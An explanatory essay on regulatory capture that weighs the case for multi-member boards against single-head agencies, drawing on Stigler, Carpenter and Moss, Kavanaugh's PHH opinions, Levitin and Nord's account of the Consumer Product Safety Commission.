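# Do Multi-Member Regulatory Boards Resist Capture Better Than Single Heads?

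## What capture is, and how regulators are headed

A regulatory agency is a public body that a legislature has empowered to write and enforce rules for part of the economy, such as banking, broadcasting or medicines. Capture occurs when a group with a narrow interest steadily shifts the agency's decisions away from the public interest and toward its own. The group is usually the regulated industry, though a trade union or a campaign group can also capture a regulator.

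Some American regulators are single-head agencies, where one official with a title such as director, administrator or comptroller makes the final decisions. At others, a board of several members decides by vote. Whether the choice affects capture is an old question, and proposals since 2024 for a regulator of the most advanced AI systems have reopened it. Defenders of boards point out that an industry has to win over several people instead of one. Defenders of a single head answer that one official can act quickly and has no colleagues to blame. Others think the number of people at the top matters less than who appoints them, who can dismiss them and where the agency's money comes from.

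### Why an industry can outbid the public

The economic theory of capture dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the idea has been associated with Stigler ever since.

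Stigler started from what the state can do for a firm through its powers to forbid, compel and tax. An industry may want to use those powers to get direct subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix prices. Cash subsidies often suit an industry poorly because every newcomer takes a share. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners got import quotas instead of cash. By his figures, the quotas cost the public at least $5 billion a year, about twice the cash sum that would have pleased the industry equally well.

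Voters had little reason to fight the oil import quotas, which cost each American roughly $25 a year, or five billion dollars in total. A citizen who studied the quotas closely enough to vote on them would have spent many hours to save $25, with almost no chance that one vote would change the policy. Oil companies gained enough from the quotas to justify a lobbying campaign. Stigler added that a legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined opponents for the next election, and cannot count on support from the many people who each gained a little. In return for favours, an industry provides "votes and resources", which include campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He also conjectured that concentrated industries can invest more in lobbying, since an industry of many small firms has trouble getting each firm to contribute.

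Stigler's evidence gave his thesis only limited support. He looked at the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler described the results of a second test, on occupational licensing, as not robust. His work is also difficult to apply to the design of agencies because, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) note in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, his classic examples were mostly rules that legislatures passed, and only to a lesser degree the decisions of agencies.

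Economists had long complained that the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the board that regulated railroads, favoured the railroads. Stigler thought this about as sensible as complaining that a grocery chain sells groceries. He wrote that getting a different ICC would require changing its political support and rewarding its members for something other than their services to the carriers. He did not discuss how many members it should have. If he was right, the form of leadership can matter only by changing what an industry must provide to get favourable regulation, or what the people in charge stand to gain.

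The economist Sam Peltzman gave the theory a more moderate shape in 1976, in "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation". His regulator wants political support from both sides. Let p be the price that the regulator sets, π(p) the industry's profit at that price, and M(p, π) the support that results. Support falls when the price rises, because consumers object, and it grows with profit, because the industry is grateful. The regulator does best at the price where the two effects cancel:

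∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) · π′(p) = 0

The first term is negative, so the second must be positive. That requires π′(p) > 0, meaning that profit is still rising with price. At the monopoly price, π′(p) is zero, so the regulator sets a lower price and gives up some of the industry's profit to calm consumers. The industry gets the monopoly price only if consumers have no political weight (∂M/∂p = 0). Capture is therefore a matter of degree, and anything that makes consumers' losses more visible or more politically damaging to the regulator should reduce it.

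Peltzman later moved further from Stigler's absolute claim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he observes that rules that do more good than harm can still protect large firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small innovator. The American banking reforms of 2010 similarly put small banks at a disadvantage. The fact that a rule benefits incumbents is therefore only weak evidence that they arranged it.

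### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss build their account on this last point. The economist Roger Noll had warned that every regulation moves money from someone to someone else, so a scholar who looks for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss therefore count a case as capture only if it meets three conditions. The accuser must state what the public interest required, specifically enough that someone could show the claim to be wrong. Policy must have shifted away from that standard and toward the industry. And the industry must have acted intentionally, and strongly enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

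Most of the famous evidence does not meet the last condition. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president by letter not to seek repeal of the law that created the ICC. He predicted that the agency would come to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, including Marver Bernstein, whose 1955 life-cycle theory holds that agencies drift toward their industries as they age. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter is evidence of what one interested observer expected in 1892, not of what the ICC later did.

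In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that Moss and Jonathan Decker searched the historical record and found essentially no evidence of capture. Later writers had attributed the refusal to the influence of existing stations that wanted no new rivals, but listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

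The strongest American candidate for a captured regulator is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business and, according to Stigler, had let in no new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss consider industry action and intent hard to prove even in this case. Congress gave a board to most of the industry regulators it created between 1887 and 1940, so the early literature had few single-head agencies to compare with boards. The fact that the ICC and the Civil Aeronautics Board were both boards is therefore weak evidence that boards are easier to capture.

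Carpenter and Moss concede that such a demanding standard will miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are the more common error. The standard also limits what any comparison of boards with single heads can establish. A researcher with data on fifty agencies can usually measure prices, fines or the number of rules, but rarely intent, so statistical findings like these can be consistent with capture without proving it.

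Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a regulation brings benefits B at a cost K, capture destroys value C, and a policy is worth having only if its net benefit reaches some threshold η. Capture is strong when B − K − C falls below η, so that the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new agency. It is weak when it reduces the net benefit but leaves it at or above η, so that the public still gains from having the regulator. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is quite rare. If they are right, few regulators are captured badly enough to justify abolishing them, and the practical question is whether boards or single heads keep C smaller.

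### How influence travels

Money reaches regulators mostly indirectly. In the United States, outright bribes are illegal, and Moss and Carpenter believe they are rare. Campaign contributions go to politicians, who choose agency heads and vote on agency budgets.

Jobs are a more personal inducement. The revolving door is the movement of staff and leaders between a regulator and the firms it regulates, and an official who hopes to work for one of those firms has a reason to please them. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) left to join the cable company Comcast. Carpenter and Moss write that just over a year earlier she had been a pivotal member, one whose vote changes the result, in a series of decisions friendly to industry. They consider this a plausible case of capture, but far from a proven one. Firms can also threaten officials with lawsuits or political trouble.

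Information can sway regulators without anyone intending anything improper. Regulators of a complex industry depend on its firms for data and for help understanding it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows that decisions may then lean toward the industry even when the regulator is honestly pursuing the public interest. Sometimes this is the best result available, because the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated.

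The last channel is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Regulators who spend their days with people from the industry can come to see its problems as the industry does, and sincerely believe that what helps the firms helps the public. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if the firms set out to shape the outlook for their own benefit, so a general change in intellectual fashion does not qualify.

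Extra members are a better defence against job offers and threats than against slanted data or shared professional assumptions. A job offer or a threat is aimed at one person, so an industry facing a board may need to make several. Slanted data can reach every member through the same staff memorandum, and members may all have absorbed their profession's assumptions before they took office.

### Favourable rules and missing ones

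Stigler worried about rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss argue that in most plausible cases of capture in recent decades, firms have instead tried to weaken regulation. They call this corrosive capture, in which organised firms make regulation less strict, in its wording or its enforcement, than the law intended or the public interest requires. Regulators can weaken regulation through active steps, as when two federal banking agencies issued rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s that kept state mortgage laws from applying to the banks and thrifts they supervised. They can also weaken it less visibly, by not writing rules or not pursuing violations.

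Firms may find it easier to unite behind lower compliance costs than behind a barrier to entry, because nearly all of them gain from lower costs, while a barrier helps some and hurts others. They also need less from the agency, which has to make a decision to create a new barrier but can leave an industry alone by doing nothing. On a board, deadlock (a tie, or the lack of a required majority) can therefore serve an industry that wants to be left alone as well as a friendly majority would.

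Inaction is hard to interpret, however. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many commentators described the Minerals Management Service, the federal offshore drilling regulator, as captured. Christopher Carrigan, in the volume that Carpenter and Moss edited, found that industry did press the agency, but that voters and legislators pressed it in the same direction. Legislators had also given it potentially incompatible aims. An idle regulator may be captured, short of money, or doing roughly what elected politicians wanted.

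### Boards and single heads in the United States

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887, and it became the model for later boards. The Eno Center for Transportation's *What's Next for Independent Regulatory Agencies?* describes the usual board as having several members from both parties, whom the Senate confirms for fixed, overlapping terms, typically of five years, and a chair designated by the president. A single head typically serves at the president's pleasure.

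| Agency | Field | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Competition, consumer protection | Board of five |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Securities markets | Board of five |
| Federal Communications Commission | Broadcasting, telecoms | Board of five |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Civilian nuclear power | Board of five |
| Federal Reserve Board | Monetary policy, bank supervision | Board of seven |
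| Environmental Protection Agency | Pollution | Administrator |
| Food and Drug Administration | Food, medicines | Commissioner |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | National banks | Comptroller |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Consumer lending | Director |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Mortgage finance companies | Director |

Titles can mislead here. The Food and Drug Administration has a commissioner and no board.

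Staggered terms slow down a change of control. On a board with five seats and five-year terms, one term ends each year, so a president who waits for terms to expire doesn't fill a majority of the seats until the third year. The FTC has five seats and seven-year terms, so on average slightly fewer than three terms expire during a four-year presidency. A president can fill a majority sooner if members resign early.

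A partisan balance requirement limits how many members may come from any one party, normally to a bare majority, but it does not guarantee the other party any seats. When President Trump dismissed both Democrats on the FTC in March 2025, the two remaining Republicans were still within the limit of three.

A board also needs a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be in office or present for it to act. The National Labor Relations Board, for example, has five seats and cannot decide cases with fewer than three members. The FTC's own rules require only a majority of the members then in office, so it can keep working with vacancies that would stop the labour board. Vacancies are simpler to handle at a single-head agency, where an acting official can usually fill in.

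A board's chair has one vote, like every other member, but often has much more power. The Eno Center for Transportation notes that the chair schedules votes and could keep a matter off the agenda. A chair who also controls the staff can make a five-member board resemble a single-head agency, with the other four members acting mainly as critics.

### Independence and the "single regulator"

Miller (1988), in *The Debate over Independent Agencies in Light of Empirical Evidence*, defines an independent agency as one whose principal officers the president cannot remove at will. These officers usually have for-cause protection, which means the law allows their removal only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. Miller treats leadership by several members as a common feature of independent agencies rather than a defining one, though people often use "board" and "independent agency" interchangeably.

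An agency can have a board without for-cause protection, or a single head with it. Miller discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Paul Verkuil to protect the single heads of executive agencies in this way. Congress later did much the same for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the Supreme Court struck the protection down in 2020. The FTC now has the opposite combination. The law still gives it a board, but on June 29, 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that the president may dismiss its members without cause, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). Comparing the old FTC with the Environmental Protection Agency cannot show whether a difference in capture comes from the board or the protection, because the old FTC had both and the EPA has neither.

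"A single regulator" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean one person in charge or one agency with jurisdiction over a whole industry. A board heads the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is close to being the sole agency for civilian reactor safety. The Comptroller of the Currency is one person, but his office shares supervision of American banking with the Federal Reserve and other agencies.

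One of the best-known formal arguments about capture concerns the number of agencies rather than the number of people heading each one. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, whose work Moss and Carpenter review, showed that splitting oversight of an industry between regulators can make collusion harder. Each regulator then holds only part of the information, which leaves it less discretion to offer the industry, and the industry has to strike more than one bargain. This result depends on dividing information, which is largely missing on a board because its members generally work from the same files and rely on the same staff. McCarty's work also suggests that splitting an agency may leave each smaller agency with less expertise of its own and more reliant on the industry for help. Adding members to a board has no obvious equivalent drawback. Banks have also exploited divided oversight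 by choosing the legal form that puts them under the least demanding supervisor.

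## The case that boards resist capture better

Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, made one of the fullest arguments for boards when he was a judge on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many disputes about agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then had a single director whom the president could dismiss only for cause. When the director ordered the mortgage company PHH to pay $109 million, PHH challenged both the penalty and the bureau's structure. In 2016 a panel of the court agreed with PHH about the structure, in an opinion Kavanaugh wrote. A majority of the full court disagreed in *PHH Corp. v. CFPB* (2018) and upheld the single director as a choice Congress was free to make. Kavanaugh dissented and repeated most of his earlier argument.

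He was interpreting the Constitution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *D.C. Circuit Upholds as Constitutional the Structure of the CFPB*, he objected that the bureau broke with historical practice and that giving one unaccountable director so much power threatened liberty. He gave capture only one paragraph in each of his opinions, and treated it as another threat to liberty because a captured agency cannot judge impartially which rules to write or whom to pursue.

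Protecting liberty and preventing capture can require different agency designs. Kavanaugh liked boards partly because a majority must agree before the agency can act against anyone, but that also benefits a firm that wants to be left alone. His own example of a director's abuse was harsh treatment of a company. The CFPB's director had raised PHH's penalty from $6 million to $109 million after adopting a new reading of the law and applying it to past conduct. The panel's remedy removed the director's for-cause protection but left one person in charge.

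Smith (1997), a World Bank staff member, had already made the case in *Utility Regulators*, and he addressed capture more directly. He was advising governments, mainly in developing countries, that were setting up agencies to oversee utilities. He compared a single regulator with a board of three to five members on eight points and favored each on four. The individual did better on speed, accountability, predictability and cost. The board was less vulnerable to improper influence and to one person's preoccupations, could reflect several perspectives, and could have members serving staggered terms.

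### Winning a majority

Kavanaugh took his central argument about capture from the law professors Lisa Bressman and Robert Thompson, who wrote in 2010 that an interest "must capture a majority of the membership rather than just one individual". On a board of five, that means three people. He also quoted Glen Robinson, a law professor and former member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who thought a single administrator gave special interests a clearer target.

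An industry that wins over only some of a board's members also gains less than one that wins over a single director. Kavanaugh observed that a board can go only as far as its middle vote. Suppose five members are setting a cap on a loan fee and favour caps of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 per cent. The middle member's choice of 4 per cent prevails. If lenders persuade her to oppose any cap, the member who wants 5 per cent becomes the middle vote, and the cap rises to 5 per cent. Persuading the member who wanted 6 per cent instead would change nothing. To abolish the cap, the lenders need three members, whereas a single director who wanted 4 per cent could abolish it alone. Formal models of lobbying can be used to price the extra votes, but the board's basic advantage comes from majority rule.

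This argument assumes that members decide independently. Kavanaugh conceded that they sometimes "move in lockstep". Smith warned governments against giving each industry's expert a seat on a board that oversees several industries, because the other members may defer to the expert, who may become that industry's regulator in practice. An electricity company would then need to win over only the electricity expert.

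A strong chair can undo the advantage in a similar way, and Kavanaugh's own dissent contains some of the evidence. To argue that presidents have more influence over boards than over the CFPB, he again quoted Robinson, who reported from personal experience in 1988 that the FCC's chairman and a handful of staff usually had "nearly total control over that agency's basic policy agenda". Kavanaugh pointed out that a chair usually cannot issue a rule alone but can block some actions. An industry may therefore need only the chair to keep an old problem ignored, though it still needs a majority to get a new rule in its favour.

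An interest group may also be able to win several seats by influencing the body that appoints the members. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed economic regulators and found that most had their leadership appointed by a single government body. If an industry has enough influence over that body, it can get three friendly members appointed without persuading any of them after they take office. Smith recommended that both the executive and the legislature take part in appointments, especially where different parties may control them.

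### Staggered terms

Staggered terms keep whoever controls appointments from replacing all five members at once and remaking the agency. Piper's *Dismantling Independence*, an analysis for the Partnership for Public Service, lists among their purposes stability between administrations and limiting the influence of any one president or appointee. Smith likewise thought staggered terms would loosen a regulator's ties to a particular government.

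Kavanaugh cited staggered terms for a different reason, to defend the president's influence over agencies. He complained that a new president could be stuck with a predecessor's CFPB director for years, whereas some seats on a board would open during each presidency. His argument bears on capture only because industries often influence regulators through the politicians who appoint them.

The CFPB's lawyers told the court that a president had an 80 per cent chance of being able to replace the director, since a five-year term will end during a given four-year presidency four times out of five. On a board with five seats and staggered five-year terms, four seats come open in four years, which is also 80 per cent. A president therefore gets the same share of appointments on average under either form. Staggering means the president fills the board's seats one a year, instead of choosing all of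 the agency's leadership or none of it.

Staggered terms protect an agency from a short period of influence much better than from a long one. Suppose an industry has a close ally in the White House for eighteen months. If a single director's term ends in that period, the industry may get a friendly replacement who serves for five years, long after the ally has lost interest or left office. On a board, it would get one or two friendly members, and the others could outvote them. But if the ally stays for a full term, the industry can have a majority by the third year, and a second friendly president can maintain that majority.

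They also work only if members serve out their terms. Kavanaugh noted that some members from the other party traditionally resign when a new president arrives. A new president can also usually name a new chair immediately. In January 2017, President Trump replaced the chairs of four major boards, including the FTC and the FCC, within a week of taking office. Dismissals can change a board even faster. Piper counts 20 members with for-cause protection whom Trump fired or tried to fire in a little over a year, and since the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, that protection no longer prevents dismissals at agencies like the FTC.

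### Members from both parties

Piper counts 33 full-time federal boards, 23 of which have some form of partisan balance requirement. Congress wanted these rules to make members argue before they decide, and to stop presidents from filling every seat with their own supporters. Kavanaugh expected multiple members to identify costs of a proposal that a single official might miss. Robinson thought the parties themselves were less important than having members with different points of view.

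A politically divided board could help most where a regulator relies on the industry's own information. A member from the minority party may hear regularly from people the majority seldom meets, such as a trade union, a consumer group or a small competitor. If a company's safety figures leave out a type of accident, one of those contacts may know, and the member can raise the omission before the vote. A single head can meet the same people, but has no colleague with a vote and a political reason to look for mistakes.

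For this to work, minority members need a way to check what they are told. A member who reads only the agency's main staff memorandum will probably miss whatever it leaves out, and on many boards the chair appoints the staff. Good analysts are also hard to keep. According to the OECD's *Human resources*, regulators often compete for staff with the industries they oversee, and more than 60 per cent of those in energy and electronic communications reported paying less than the sector did. A minority member with even a few capable staff of her own can question an industry's figures much more effectively.

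Members must also disagree about the industry they regulate. Two parties can disagree about abortion and taxes and still take money from the same banks. The board must also have opposition members, and Piper counted nine boards that had none.

### The warning in a dissent

The last argument is that a board contains its own monitors, because a member who thinks the agency has gone too far can publish a dissent after a vote. The law professor Rachel Barkow made this argument in 2010, comparing a dissent to a fire alarm that prompts Congress and the public to look more closely. Kavanaugh took the argument from her and added, in his 2018 version, that this works particularly well on a bipartisan board.

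In an invented case, a product-safety board is writing a rule for gas heaters. Its staff recommend an automatic shut-off valve, which would add $12 to the price of a heater and prevent an estimated 40 deaths a year. The manufacturers' association objects and sends the board a draft that requires only a warning label. The board adopts the label by three votes to two, explaining that valves need further study.

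One of the two dissenters then publishes her reasons. She gives the staff's estimate of 40 deaths, which the majority left out of its announcement, and points out that the board received no new evidence about valves between the staff's recommendation and the vote. She also prints the label rule next to the manufacturers' draft, and most of the wording is identical.

A reporter can write the story from the dissent without a leak. A legislator can ask the chair at a hearing what further study the valves required. A consumer group that sues can use the dissent to help show that the board ignored its own evidence. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, the dissent specifies what the public interest required and shows that policy moved away from it. It also gives investigators a lead on what the industry did, though matching text does not prove that the draft changed anyone's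 vote.

If a single director had adopted the same label, the staff would have known everything the dissenter knew, but they would have had to risk their careers to make it public, while a board member can publish a dissent as part of her job. The prospect of a dissent may also change the decision. A majority that expects the 40 deaths to appear in print has to either require the valve or give a better reason for not requiring it than the need for further study.

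The dissenter in this example can see the staff's file, has the time and help to understand it, and is free to publish what she finds. Somebody outside the agency also has to care. If the legislators who oversee the board are friends of the manufacturers, her dissent may have little effect. Dissenting is also harder if the chair keeps the valve off the agenda, because there is no decision to dissent from, although a determined member can still give a speech or write to Congress. Dissents are therefore better at exposing rules that favour the industry than at exposing a failure to make rules.

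Piper describes how dismissals and a resignation left only an acting chairman on the five-seat Consumer Product Safety Commission. He now exercises the whole board's authority, and has continued to issue safety standards and settle with companies that knowingly concealed defects. The commission has also changed its cost-benefit method to put a lower value on the loss of children's lives. None of this proves capture, but the chairman has no colleagues in office who could object from the inside.

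### The evidence behind the advice

Nearly all of this case rests on reasoning alone. Smith offered no data for his ratings and cited no study that compared boards with individuals. The World Bank published his paper with a notice that its conclusions were not official policy. Readers cannot check his advice against any cases, though it may well reflect long experience with new regulators.

Kavanaugh's opinions cite many more sources but offer little more evidence. He quoted four scholarly works to support the claim that boards are harder to capture, but the quoted passages are all arguments or observations, not measurements. Barkow wrote only that having one person at the top "can" make capture easier. Robert Cushman wrote in his 1941 history of the commissions that in 1913 it had "seemed easier" to protect a board than one official, but he was writing about political control, not industry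 pressure.

In the 2016 opinion, Kavanaugh cited corporate law scholar Stephen Bainbridge's review of experimental evidence that groups make better decisions than individuals. Better judgment is useful in a regulator, but a group that solves problems well may still give in to a lobbyist. His 2018 dissent cites Bainbridge but no longer mentions the experiments.

Kavanaugh also relied on legislators' intent. Senator Francis Newlands, who sponsored the law that created the FTC, said in 1914 that a single head might suit an agency that only investigated and published, but that one exercising judgment and discretion needed a commission. His speech helps explain why Congress chose a board, but he could not have known whether the board would resist capture.

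Specialists did not agree on the reasoning either. A group of scholars of financial regulation filed a brief in the same case, through the law firm Gupta Wessler (2017), and described the CFPB's structure as itself an attempt to deal with regulatory capture, the same danger that worried Kavanaugh.

The largest body of data among these works counts against part of the case. In *The Independent Agency Myth*, Devins and Lewis used surveys of 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives, taken in 2014 and 2020. They concluded that staggered terms, partisan balance and for-cause protection neither produced nonpartisan expertise nor kept presidents from controlling agencies. Unlike Smith and Kavanaugh, they could compare independent agencies with executive ones. But they studied expertise and presidential control, and an agency can obey the president without serving an industry. Their results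 most weaken the argument from staggered terms, which depends on slowing down the politicians through whom an industry may be working. The results bear much less on the claim that a lobbyist who approaches the members directly needs three votes instead of one.

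## The case that a single head resists capture better

Getting three votes from a board is harder for a lobbyist than getting one director's signature, if each board member is as hard to win over as the director. Sitaraman and Dobkin (2019), in *The Choice Between Single Director Agencies and Multimember Commissions*, doubt that boards deserve their good reputation. They recommend that anyone designing a new agency presume that one person will run it. They separate this choice from the question of the agency's independence, though earlier scholars had usually treated the two together.

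They prefer a single head mainly because one person can carry out the law more effectively, and because everyone knows whom to blame when the agency fails. They accept that a board's debates and dissents can be useful, but call these benefits "wildly overvalued". They are more cautious about capture, suggesting only that boards "might suffer from more acute industry capture". Their essay offers no statistical comparison of the two forms, and they note that little earlier research had examined the choice systematically. They are confident about effectiveness and blame, but would need further argument to show that either one makes capture harder.

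### One person to blame

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in American Banker's *What the CFPB 'Commission' Debate Is Really About* that board members can blame one another and cite the need for compromise, while a single director has no one else to blame.

Blame matters because an industry has to compensate an official for it. Suppose a single director would accept the damage to her reputation from weakening a rule only in return for a later job worth $3 million. On a board of five, the industry needs three members. If each expects as much blame as the director would get, the industry has to offer three such jobs, worth $9 million in total. If the three share the blame equally, each will settle for $1 million, and the industry pays the same $3 million. The board is cheaper to capture only if some of the blame disappears because the public loses track of who voted for what.

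A recorded vote makes board members less likely to blame each other for inaction, but if the chair never schedules one, each member can describe a colleague as the obstacle. A single director who leaves a rule unwritten for five years has no colleague to blame.

Clear responsibility helps only if someone is able and willing to penalize the person responsible. In *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, Zywicki objected that the CFPB had a single director with very little accountability. The president could not dismiss the director at will, Congress did not vote on the bureau's budget, and the Federal Reserve, which housed the bureau, could not review its decisions. So although the director was clearly responsible, few people could impose a penalty. Since 2020 the president has been able to dismiss the director at will, but that helps only if the president objects to how the bureau is favoring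 the industry.

### The ability to act

The belief that one head works better than several is much older than modern regulation. *Collegial State Administration* (Goodsell, 1981) recounts that Prussia replaced its administrative councils with single-headed departments after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. About a century later, the sociologist Max Weber argued that "collegial" administration, in which several officials decide together, inevitably gives way to offices under one head. He thought governments increasingly needed precision, speed, consistency, discipline and clear responsibility.

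Weber was explaining efficiency, not capture, and his prediction has held up poorly among regulators, where boards are still common. He also credited collegial bodies with deliberating more, reconciling opposing views and drawing on the knowledge and authority of influential private people. At a regulator, some of those people are likely to come from the industry it regulates. Goodsell nevertheless wanted American states to bring back boards to run their departments.

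Speed matters for capture because delay benefits an industry that wants to avoid regulation. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the CFPB, required it and other agencies to write rules. According to Levitin, the CFPB finished all of its Dodd-Frank rules on time while still hiring its first staff. He contrasted it with two boards, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives. Both still had important rules outstanding about six years after the law passed.

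This comparison is useful but overstates the single director's advantage. The act also required a rule on small-business lending data, which the CFPB did not finish until 2023. Many of the act's mortgage provisions were due to take effect in January 2013 whether or not the bureau had written rules, so lenders themselves needed the bureau to explain them. Funding also differed, since the CFPB draws its money from the Federal Reserve while Congress sets the two boards' budgets. Wilmarth (2012), in *The Financial Services Industry's Misguided Quest*, reports that financial firms and their trade associations used the budget process to slash both boards' funds, which impaired their work on Dodd-Frank.

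Unlike a single head, a board can be stalled by a tied vote. Levitin's main example is the Federal Election Commission, whose six seats were then split evenly by party. A board with an odd number of members can also tie if one steps aside over a conflict of interest, as Mary Jo White often had to do when she chaired the SEC. Levitin repeats a suggestion that companies might hire her husband's law firm to make her step aside. This would be a cheap and legal way to stall a regulator, but he names no company that did it.

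Vacancies can leave a board unable to act. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) reports that a growing number of boards have lost their quorum, in many cases after the president claimed a broad power to dismiss members.

A board without a quorum cannot write a new safety rule or punish a violation, but it also cannot repeal an old rule or grant an exemption. The acting director of a single-head agency can do all of these things. Empty seats may therefore suit an industry that only wants to avoid new rules and penalties, but an industry that wants a repeal or an exemption needs someone in office.

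Sitaraman and Dobkin reject the argument, which Kavanaugh also made, that a board's slowness protects liberty, calling it the "safeguards of liberty fallacy". Delay may spare a mortgage company an unlawful penalty, but it doesn't help a borrower the company has cheated.

Levitin would leave it to the courts to restrain bad regulators. Courts can check unlawful rules and penalties because the firm harmed by one will usually sue. They are much weaker against inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Relying on courts instead of fellow board members would therefore protect firms from a zealous director better than it would protect the public from an idle one.

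### Colleagues who can only object

Levitin also doubts that a board's minority restrains its majority. He argues that boards work by majority rule, so members of the president's party can ignore the others. The Government in the Sunshine Act, an open-meetings law, makes frank discussion harder by requiring any conversation among more than two members to be public.

Nancy Nord, a Republican member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, described the problem from her own experience in "Too Many Commissioners", an article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (winter 2012–13). In 2008 Congress gave her agency a long list of rules to write, impossibly short deadlines and no extra money. The commission then had only two members, Nord and a Democrat, so neither could act alone. They agreed on more than 25 rules and other significant actions in nine months.

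Under President Obama the board grew to three Democrats and two Republicans, and important questions were routinely decided three to two. According to Nord, the majority settled policy and then announced it to the minority, who occasionally won a point on a side issue. She published her objections in written statements and on a blog. When a Democrat left in 2011, the board was evenly divided again. It slowly reached some reasonable agreements but mostly put off the hardest questions until one party had a majority.

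Nord concluded that a single administrator would be no more political than the board and would waste less time on quarrels. She cited the agency's first chairman, Richard Simpson, who had also criticized management by committee. She would rely on cost-benefit analysis, public comment, White House review and the courts to catch a single administrator's mistakes.

Her story can support a different lesson, because the most productive period she describes came when two people from opposing parties both had to agree, although a new law was also pressing them. She complained that the majority regulated too heavily, without weighing the costs, and never claimed that manufacturers had captured it. Her experience is good evidence that dissents seldom changed the outcome on that board, but it reveals little about whether a dissent would have exposed a favour to industry, because she was not dissenting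 from such favours.

Minority members can also be useful without changing a vote. Public Knowledge's *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies* points out that they can demand information from the staff, ask awkward questions at open meetings and pass what they learn to Congress. In *Administrative Dissents*, Jacobs reviews four decades of separate statements at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and argues that they help constrain agencies' discretion. Her evidence covers a much longer period than Nord's and more than one board, which makes it hard to dismiss dissents as mere show.

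Sitaraman and Dobkin add that supporters of boards underrate asymmetric polarisation, in which one American party, usually taken to be the Republicans, has moved further from the centre than the other. Debate is most useful when members might persuade each other. If one party's members mainly want the agency to do less, they can use board seats to slow its work when they are in the minority and halt it when they are in the majority. Members who want an active regulator gain less from minority seats, because a minority cannot make an agency act.

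This is a serious objection to partisan balance but a weaker argument for a single head. A party that opposes regulation will win the presidency about half the time, and it then controls all of a single-head agency, with no opposition members to object.

### Whether boards are easier to capture

The suspicion that boards are especially prone to capture goes back at least to Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which divided an agency's life into gestation, youth, maturity and old age. In Bernstein's account, public anger at an industry produces the agency, which starts out as a crusader. The public and most politicians then lose interest, until the industry is almost the only group still paying attention. The agency comes to see its job as keeping the industry healthy and ends up protecting it.

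Bernstein thought independence made this worse, because an agency cut off from the president has no powerful ally when the industry attacks it. He also considered independence a danger to democratic control. Neither point depends much on how many people run the agency. An agency led by a single director with strong protection against dismissal would be just as isolated, and would presumably decline in the same way.

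In 1971 the Ash Council, a panel that advised President Nixon on government organisation, made similar complaints. It argued that boards were slow, made policy case by case, put off able candidates, left nobody clearly accountable and were too remote from the president and Congress. The council, named after its chairman, the businessman Roy Ash, proposed single administrators for securities, power and consumer protection, and for a new transport agency that would absorb three existing boards, including the Interstate Commerce Commission.

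The council would have kept a board for broadcasting, where it was wary of giving one person so much power, and a small board for antitrust. In making the broadcasting exception, the council conceded a good deal to supporters of boards, because it accepted that several people are safer than one where misuse of power would do the most harm. Congress did not adopt the plan.

The economist Roger Noll criticised the Ash Council's proposals the same year in *Reforming Regulation*, written for the Brookings Institution. He thought the council had misread the cause of bad regulation. In his account, regulators judge their performance by others' reactions, such as lawsuits and complaints from Congress, and a well-organised industry can produce far more of these than scattered consumers can. A single administrator would face the same lawsuits and complaints. Noll's criticism is still the main objection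 to curing capture by changing the number of people at the top, and it applies to boards as much as to single heads.

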